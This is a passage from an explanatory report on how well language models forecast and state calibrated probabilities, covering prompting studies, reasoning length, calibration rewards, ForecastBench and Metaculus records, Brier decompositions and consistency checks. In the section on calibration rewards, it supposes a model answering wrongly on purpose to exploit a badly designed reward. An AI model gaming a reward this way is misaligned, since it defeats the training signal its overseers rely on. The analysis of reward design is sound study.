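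A simpler analysis did find significant gains of 0.015 to 0.019 from three instructions: asking about 100 similar cases, starting from a base rate, and stating a general principle before answering. It probably overstates the certainty of these gains because it treated all the forecasts as independent, although the roughly 390 forecasts for each instruction covered only 100 questions. Even a gain of 0.011 would be worth having if real, since that is the expected penalty for being about ten percentage points away from the right probability.

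The harm from Bayesian reasoning is better established. The four models' scores averaged about 0.216 across all the instructions, and adding 0.03 brings that to 0.246, hardly better than answering 50% every time. The forecasts also became more extreme, but this can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning step by step moved forecasts almost as far from 50% as proposing several answers did, yet it came with slightly better scores rather than much worse ones.

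Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it properly. The inputs may have been a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Jhang found that working through the arithmetic made models far more accurate when the problem supplied the probabilities, but a forecasting model has to estimate them itself. For Corvane, it might start from 18%, then double the odds for the late payments, again for the loan and again for a worried analyst. That gives 64%, even though the three facts largely reflect the same shortage of cash. Schoenegger's experiment is a good reason not to ask a model for Bayesian updating based on its impressions, but it isn't evidence against calculating from records.

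In a second experiment, the researchers combined the more promising instructions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Telling the model both to start from a base rate and to reason step by step produced no gain. One of the most elaborate prompts, written by superforecasters, asked the model to state odds, think of two or three related statements, revise the odds assuming each was true, and then give a final figure. It made forecasts worse by 0.023. The reasoning models followed much the same pattern. They scored 0.216 and 0.217, compared with 0.207 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

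These models are all old, and the prompts contained no news or records, so a model told to start from a base rate had to take one from its training data or make one up. The same instruction might help a current model much more if it can look up the failed airlines.

### Longer reasoning and calibration

Most research on reasoning and confidence uses questions with known answers, and its results seem to conflict. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size and family on six sets of 1,000 questions. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the other three, the ordinary model had a higher AUROC, apparently because the questions were multiple-choice. Ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was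 among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the nearest option.

Both sorts of model wrote out steps before answering, so the comparison shows only what a model gains from training to reason at length, which includes trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps. To see how this longer reasoning affected confidence, the researchers cut it off at many points and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. In one example, the model answered "Cleisthenes" every time, but its confidence rose after it wrote that he had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again once it had ruled Pericles out.

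The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their reasoning went on, and it got worse when the researchers removed the alternatives and second thoughts from the text. Koriat and colleagues found something similar in people, whose calibration improved when they wrote down a reason against their answer. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) varied how long a single model, DeepSeek R1-32B, reasoned before giving an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Forcing the model to reason for longer made its confidence a better predictor of whether the answer was right.

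Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, concluded that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". They compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Averaged over all questions, however, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error rose much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

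A model can become better calibrated even as it becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model rates every answer 80% and gets 60% of them right, a gap of 20 points. After longer reasoning, it rates every answer 90% and gets 75% right. The gap has shrunk to 15 points, although the model is more confident in each of its mistakes. If longer reasoning had raised its accuracy only to 62%, the gap would have grown to 28 points. So the effect on calibration depends on how much accuracy rises relative to confidence, which depends on the questions.

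Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested one of the same pairs of models as Yoon and colleagues, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The pair consists of an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on reasoning texts generated with DeepSeek's larger models. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first, then the reasoning model's.

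| Questions | Tested by | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Zeng and colleagues | 10% → 66% | 0.75 → 0.24 | 0.70 → 0.81 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Yoon and colleagues | 72% → 73% | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| NonambigQA (general knowledge) | Yoon and colleagues | 52% → 49% | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| FreshQA (factual) | Zeng and colleagues | 35% → 36% | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 0.77 |
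| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 5% → 7% | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.61 |

The reasoning model was better, or almost exactly as good, at separating right answers from wrong ones on every set. Its calibration was worse only on FreshQA and SimpleQA, the two sets where it got the fewest answers right. Gains in accuracy can't explain the whole pattern, because calibration improved on both general-knowledge sets even though accuracy hardly rose on one and fell on the other. Reasoning probably helps least when a model lacks the necessary fact, since the model can work out the solution to an equation but not a date it never learned. The choice of measure also matters, because on FreshQA the reasoning model had a higher AUROC but worse calibration. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Yoon and colleagues asked for confidence in ten labeled ranges and Zeng and colleagues did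 not.

On the two factual sets that Zeng and colleagues used, the ordinary model also declined to answer far more questions than the reasoning model did, 2,492 compared with 76. The calibration error covered only the questions each model attempted, so it left out those the ordinary model had declined, which were probably harder. This may account for some of the ordinary model's advantage, though a user is still worse off with a confident wrong answer than with "I don't know".

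Size or training may matter as well. On SimpleQA, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration error of 0.32, compared with 0.52 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same developer. R1 also answered more questions correctly.

Length itself doesn't seem to raise confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, average confidence was nearly the same for short and long texts. Zeng and colleagues found that models were more confident when they wrote less, perhaps because easy questions need less reasoning.

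Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) suggest in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that long reasoning could do harm because a model's first few sentences commit it to an answer and everything it writes afterwards builds on them. The case for a wrong answer then grows more consistent without becoming more likely to be true. This is plausible, but their experiment is very weak evidence for it. They varied the amount of reasoning in only one small model, on 47 trick questions, and could use only 574 responses from 1,368 requests. Contrary to the paper's title, the calibration error fell with more reasoning, from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every level. The calibration error can't be smaller than that difference, so some of these figures must be wrong.

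None of these experiments involved forecasts. A question about next year's bankruptcies is like SimpleQA in that no amount of reasoning can supply the missing fact, but it is also like mathematics in that a forecaster can combine a base rate with evidence step by step. Sarfati and colleagues found that reasoning hardly changed the confidence of their forecasting model, so results from quizzes may not carry over.

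### Asking for confidence separately

The bank must also decide whether to ask for the reasoning and the number together. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied the internal activity of three open-weight models on four sets of questions. They found one pattern that carried information about calibration and another that carried information about the confidence the model stated. The two were orthogonal, so a change along one implied no change along the other. When a model reasoned and stated its confidence in the same response, the reasoning disrupted the pattern for stated confidence and calibration got worse, which Miao and Ungar call the "Reasoning Contamination Effect". They improved calibration by reading the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and then steering the stated number towards it.

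Yoon and colleagues also asked for everything in one turn, and their reasoning models were well calibrated by comparison. Both findings can be right, because that study mainly compared different models, not different ways of asking the same one. If the contamination effect is general, the bank might do better to let the model finish its analysis and then ask for the probability in a new request.

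A test of whether asking for reasoning improves the numbers should keep the answer format the same. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for confidence in several formats. One was a number from 0 to 100. Another let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that rates an answer 90% should not pass on it. The study concluded that stated confidence varies too much with the format to be treated as a stable property of a model. If the format changes when reasoning is requested, a shift from 3% to 6% might come from the format rather than the reasoning.

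### Reviewing a number already given

Mei and colleagues came closest to testing the practice of justifying a number afterwards. They gave a model's reasoning and answer to a second model in a fresh session and had it state its own confidence in the answer. In one example, the question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra.

The first model used rough biographical dates to guess 1961, when the right answer was 1969, and gave its guess 75% confidence. The reviewer lowered the confidence to 20% on the grounds that the dates were inexact and the reasoning had not verified them.

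The reviewer's instructions made a large difference. A neutral request to reason about the uncertainty slightly increased the average calibration error. Telling the reviewer to find flaws reduced it, especially on SimpleQA. Having the reviewer look for flaws without seeing the original confidence also reduced the average error, but slightly increased the error on an easier dataset. The reviews helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

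A reviewer told to find flaws may simply lower every probability. That would reduce an overconfident model's calibration error, but so would subtracting 15 points from each probability. Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error, so their results don't show whether the reviews identified which answers were wrong.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because reviewers that read identical reasoning gave different confidence scores depending on how the researchers asked for them. Drawing a second answer from the original model and combining it with the first improved the confidence scores much more than a review did, without the extra computation of a review pass.

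For Corvane, the airport could give a fresh session the calculation without the 31% and ask what is wrong with it. This might reveal that five airlines are too few for a reference class, or that the late payments and the loan overlap. Asking the original model "Why 31%?" is less promising because it invites more reasons for the same figure.

### Rewarding calibration in training

Instructions can only draw on what a model has already learned about its own reliability, whereas training can add to it. The method that Sarfati and colleagues describe, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and then receives

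reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is proper, so the model earns most by stating p, its actual chance of being right, which earns p² on average. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first c, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and rating it 0%. With the logarithmic score, a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose even if the c were kept. An answer with an even chance of being right, honestly rated 50%, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer rated 0% would earn zero.

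Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
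| Reward with the Brier term | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers evidently rated nearly everything 100%. Because 63% of its answers were right, this gave a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Adding the Brier term to the reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the term cut the calibration error to less than half of what the ordinary reward produced, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points.

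Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the same formula multiplied out, so their experiment in effect repeats the earlier one with different questions. The calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

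They also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that carried a marker rose from 38% to 59%. A marker beside "3 of 20 airlines" would be more useful to someone checking a forecast than a lower final number, because it shows which step to check.

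In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before reasoning and after answering. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate how often it would solve a problem like this one, but after answering it can assess the particular answer it produced. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the first number is 75% on every attempt, while the target for the second is 100% on the six successes and 0% on the two failures.

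On mathematics problems, this reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error to 0.028, compared with 0.092 for Damani and colleagues' reward. On three other sets of questions, the model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points between the two statements when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Reasoning therefore moved the model's confidence in the right direction, but not very far. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 5% of answers right, its calibration error was still 0.296.

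The same experiments show that a low calibration error can be misleading. A 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had a calibration error of 0.023, nearly the lowest of all. But its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, so it was probably stating the same confidence for nearly every problem.

Calibration rewards are also less effective at teaching a model to use numbers it rarely writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, before such training, three models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. A model learns only from the responses it produces, so one that almost never writes "20%" is almost never rewarded for it, even when 20% would have earned more. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier-based reward, its confidence stayed bunched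 at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to show the model equal numbers of examples at every confidence level before the rewards begin. This reduced the calibration error after training from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. It also improved AUROC on both.

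All these methods need thousands of questions with known answers, and the experiments used mathematics, science and factual questions. A model trained on those questions might still be badly calibrated when it predicts bankruptcies. The calibration rewards also score only the answer and the number, so they don't reward a model for explaining how it reached the number.

### How longer explanations affect readers

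Even if reasoning improves a number, showing all of it to readers can make them trust the number too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when those answers were no more accurate. Human raters in the Good Judgment Project were similarly swayed by long rationales. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect the models' actual confidence, people judged the models' accuracy better.

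A loan officer who reads two pages about X may therefore trust the 3% more than one who reads two lines, even though the forecast is the same. The bank could let the model reason at whatever length gives the best scores, then show the officer only the base rate, the main evidence on each side and the calculation. It should keep the full reasoning on file, because that may reveal influences on the forecast that the short version omits.

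## What a track record can and cannot justify

A bank that trusted a model's past forecasts enough might not want an explanation. Most people treat weather services this way. A farmer who sees a 30% chance of rain doesn't ask for the equations behind it and probably couldn't check them. If, year after year, it has rained on about 30% of the days when the service forecast a 30% chance, the farmer has better evidence for the number than a derivation could give. A mistake in a derivation can go unnoticed, but if it persists, it will eventually show up in the track record.

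This argument is stronger for language models. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that experts and language models share "a talent for plausible self-justification", and that results change how we view their explanations. A reliabilist judges a credence by the process that produced it, so a good track record is nearly enough to justify it.

A weather service's track record is unusually easy to assess because the service forecasts the same kind of event every day and learns the outcome within hours. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual ways of analyzing a Brier score generally assume repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain or no rain. These methods don't readily apply to forecasters who answer questions on many topics over different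 periods, which is what people ask language models to do.

### AI systems against superforecasters

The best-known record of AI forecasts comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock. Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as stock prices or counts of riots. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

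Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

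A test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so "indistinguishable" here means that the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap in either direction. The Institute also cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The superforecasters and the current systems have answered different questions, and the adjustment used to compare them becomes less reliable over time. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, writes in *The Copier Line* that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been settled, yet those 57 determine half of their overall score.

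Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 figures describe individuals who worked largely alone and rarely revised their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. It also says that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know which data series the questions come from and can prepare for them, which the 2024 forecasters could not do.

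These are good reasons to doubt that AI has matched superforecasters at their best, but they matter less to a bank whose alternative to a model is one busy analyst.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July report. More recent evidence comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which compares professional forecasters with AI bots on the same questions and so needs no extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The two teams are now about level, although four of the professionals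 still outscored every individual bot.

### Copying the market price

An AI system can do well on prediction-market questions without forecasting anything, by copying the market's probability. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that ForecastBench's tournament gives entrants this probability. They found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

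Dominus tested whether any entry had predicted better than the market price. Of 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries would look good by luck.

The benchmark is the price on the due date, which isn't quite the price that Dominus says the forecasters "were handed". The price in the prompt is typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due, as Bastani and colleagues also state, and it is less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore lose to the benchmark on average, and some of the 442 may have done little worse. Dominus also makes a fairer comparison, with the price in the prompt. Copying that price would have earned an index of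 about 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no higher. Entrants that could search the web have less excuse, since they could have looked up the newer price.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median each beat the due-date price when tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers testing them alone legitimate because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their title in earlier tournaments, but doubtful for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for its high position on the same leaderboard.

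One developer, Murphy (2026), reports a clearer win over the market price in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*. In a test on past questions, with searches restricted to material from before each forecast date, Murphy's BLF system scored 85.2 on market questions, compared with 81.5 for the price alone. Cassi's system, GPT-5 and two others did not do detectably better or worse than the price. Later information can still leak into such a test, although an audit put the leakage at only 1.5%.

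A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market price and still add information to it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions. Combining the two sets of forecasts gave better results than using the market's alone.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, measured how much forecasts add to the market price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Combining a typical model's forecast with the price improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001 nats, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 0.1% more probability (for example, 50.05% instead of 50%). Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or about 9% more probability, but that figure comes from a single round in 2024. Systems that did their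 own research seemed to add slightly more than ordinary models, but Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems itself, treats this only as a hypothesis.

A model's score on market questions depends partly on seeing the market price. Without the price, BLF's index on these questions fell from 84.2 to 77.1. Without web search as well, it fell to 68.7. Dominus made a similar comparison using ForecastBench's baseline models, which have no search tools. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

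If a model gives X a 3% chance of bankruptcy because a market does, the estimate may be excellent, but it is the market's judgment, and the bank could have looked it up. When the airport asks about Corvane, which has no market, it might rely on the model's high ForecastBench score without realizing that much of that score came from using market prices. The airport should ask how the model scored on questions where it had no market price to use.

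A rationale can show that a forecast relies on a market. Good Judgment summarizes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. In its rationale for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

### Why calibration does not justify each forecast

If the model's record is its own and is perfectly calibrated, it justifies the model's forecasts as a set. It doesn't show that the forecast for any one company is good, because a model could achieve the same record by giving every company the base rate, say 3%, and ignoring what distinguishes one company from another.

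The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to detect this in 1973. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (n/N)(b − r)²
- resolution = Σ (n/N)(r − m)²
- uncertainty = m(1 − m)

Here the forecaster gives the probability b to n of the N cases. The event happened in a share r of those n cases and in a share m of all N. Reliability is the calibration part of Dunn's two-part split, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Dunn's refinement part equals uncertainty minus resolution. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates cases where the event is common from cases where it is rare. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

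In a new invented set of 100 airlines, 10 failed within a year. Twenty of the 100 had been losing money, and 6 of those failed. Of the other 80, 4 failed.

| Forecaster | Loss-making airlines | Other airlines | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Considers losses | 30% | 5% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
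| Considers losses but exaggerates | 60% | 5% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.098 |

The base-rate forecaster has a perfect calibration record but no resolution. Its forecasts are all 10%, so nobody can use them to tell one airline from another. The exaggerator gets the worst Brier score, but an airport that had seen its record would find it more useful than the base-rate forecaster, because the airport could learn to read "60%" as 30%.

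The 30% in the middle row also doesn't have to be right for each loss-making airline. Suppose ten of the twenty had paid their suppliers late, and five of those ten failed, compared with one of the ten that paid on time. The failure rates are then 50% and 10%, so the forecaster's 30% is wrong for both groups, although it is perfectly calibrated for the two together.

Computer scientists have a stronger demand, called multicalibration, that would expose this. It requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group on a list, as well as overall. For each group and each stated probability v,

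|share of events that happened among cases in the group given v − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, so an airline can count as loss-making, late-paying and regional at once. The base-rate forecaster fails as soon as the list includes loss-making airlines, because it gives them 10% and they fail 30% of the time. The forecaster who considers losses passes that check but fails once the list includes late payers. The method by which Roth and colleagues reconcile two models is similar, since it finds a group on which a model is wrong on average and corrects it there.

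The overall figure isn't enough because it can hide bias in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched the outcomes, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

Murphy's BLF system takes a modest step towards multicalibration. It adjusts its forecasts separately for each source of questions, because a single adjustment for all sources pulled forecasts too far towards the middle where extreme ones were justified.

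Checking multicalibration takes a lot of data. Ten groups and ten probability levels make a hundred combinations, and checking each with 100 cases could take up to 10,000 settled forecasts. Even then, a rate of 10% would have a standard error of three percentage points. Someone also has to choose the groups, which raises the reference class problem again. A forecaster that passes has shown that its numbers are right on average for every listed kind of airline that includes Corvane. This supports Corvane's number much better than overall calibration does, but it doesn't show that the number is right for Corvane in particular.

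### When a record transfers to a new question

A record supports a new forecast only if the new question is of a kind the record covers. Alexander describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. A bank often needs to answer such questions, such as how likely X is to fail if its owner stops putting in money. A good score on ordinary questions wouldn't show that a model can answer conditional ones.

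Superforecasters have the same limitation. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which it has now done. One such miss proves little, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters, despite their better forecasting record, did no better overall than specialists on 38 questions from a tournament on long-term risks.

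The track record must also come from the same system. When Murphy replaced BLF's underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and changed nothing else, its index on market questions fell by 3.8 points. Using one run instead of the average of five lowered the index across all questions by 1.2 points. Alur and colleagues also found single forecasts unstable. Their system makes many forecasts, has a supervising model investigate the disagreements, and then applies a statistical correction. A loan officer who types a question into a chatbot built on the same model gets none of this, so the system's record does not apply to the chatbot's answer.

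Sources matter at least as much as the model for a system's accuracy. Removing web search lowered BLF's index on market questions by 8.4 points, more than twice the effect of switching to the smaller model. A system with a good record on large listed companies, which newspapers cover every day, may find almost nothing about a regional airline like Corvane. Its probability for Corvane would then come from a process closer to the version without search.

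Finally, the record must contain enough settled cases. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters gave the eventual winner in Iowa a 52% chance, and the market gave him 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The races were also not independent, because a national swing can move many of them at once.

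Checking small probabilities takes far more cases. If a model gives 100 companies a 3% chance of failing and three of them fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. A bank that would act differently at 8% could not rely on that record. With 30 failures among 1,000 such companies, the range narrows to about 2% to 4.3%. Only forecasts of about 3% count towards these totals, so a record of two thousand forecasts might contain too few. Bankruptcies also cluster in recessions, so a thousand forecasts from one calm year provide much less evidence than a thousand spread over twenty years.

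Developers replace their models long before such a record can accumulate. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new entry on its main leaderboard, and earlier results can soon change. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them. A bank could get a provisional record for a new version faster by running it on several hundred bankruptcy questions that closed after its training data ends, with later news blocked. The bank would have to test the whole system it intends to use, with the same instructions, searches and number of runs, and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

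## Consistency checks and claims that will never be settled

Researchers will have to wait two decades to check a forecast about whether a company will still exist in 2045, and they may never be able to check one about whether Claude is conscious. They can still test the probability a model states in such cases by comparing it with the model's answers to related questions, rewording the question to see whether the number changes, or asking the model to make decisions and seeing whether they fit the stated probability.

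### A claim and its denial

Suppose a model gives Corvane Air a 31% chance of failing within a year and, in a separate conversation, a 79% chance of still flying after a year. Exactly one of these must happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. They are incoherent, meaning that they violate the rules of probability.

If the model treated these numbers as fair prices, it would pay €31 for a ticket worth €100 if Corvane fails, and €79 for a ticket worth €100 if Corvane survives. A bettor who sold it both tickets would collect €110 and pay out €100 whatever happened. If the probabilities had added up to 90%, the bettor could have made €10 by buying both tickets instead. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

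Few models place bets, but incoherence also reduces accuracy. If the model had said 26% for failure and 74% for survival, the sum of its two squared errors would have been lower whether Corvane failed (1.095 instead of 1.100) or survived (0.135 instead of 0.140).

The airport's more practical worry is that its decision would depend on how an employee phrased the question. It would stop giving Corvane credit at a 25% risk. The first answer is above that threshold, while the second implies a risk of only 21%.

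Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the bettor's guaranteed profit into a measure of incoherence. Their bettor trades in a market whose prices follow a logarithmic score. If a model gives p to a claim and q to its denial, the profit is

violation = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The violation is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 31% and 79% it is 0.013. The researchers counted 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the violation for 50% and 60%. The same error produces a larger violation near the ends of the scale. A model that gave X a 3% chance of bankruptcy and an 87% chance of avoiding it would also be ten percentage points off, but its violation would be 0.038.

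They built ten checks of this kind. One requires a model to give the same answer when a question is reworded. Another requires its conditional probabilities to be consistent, so if it gives a 50% chance that Corvane's lender refuses to extend the loan, and a 60% chance that Corvane fails if the lender refuses, it must give a 30% chance that both happen.

The tested models are now old, and they often failed the checks. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the denial check on 58% of the pairs built from questions on forecasting websites, and the rewording check on 56%.

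Forecasters that did better on the conditional check also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. The denial check was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. All ten checks combined gave 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. Much of the link may therefore exist because better models do better at most things.

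Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster, GPT-4o-mini, by making it coherent. They asked it related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent, much as 31% and 79%, which should add up to 100%, would become roughly 26% and 74%. The model became more consistent on the checks they used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

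A model can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything. It would fail the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and this may be one reason that check is more informative.

### Whether probabilities obey the axioms

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied similar checks to newer systems. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For 100 of the texts, the labels were that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

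One study compared Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's probabilities came both from its token probabilities for "yes" and "no" and from asking it to state them.

| System | Average distance of the sum from 100% | Pairs more than 10 points out | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 19.0% | 6.7% |
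| Qwen, stated probabilities | 12.2 points | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 29.3 points | 66.5% | 41.7% |

According to its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its denial in 196 of the 480 pairs. Its stated probabilities tended towards accepting both. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how researchers obtain the probabilities. The researchers had also switched off Qwen's reasoning, and a model that reasons first might make the two answers consistent. They cite another study in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly consistent probabilities for claims and their denials.

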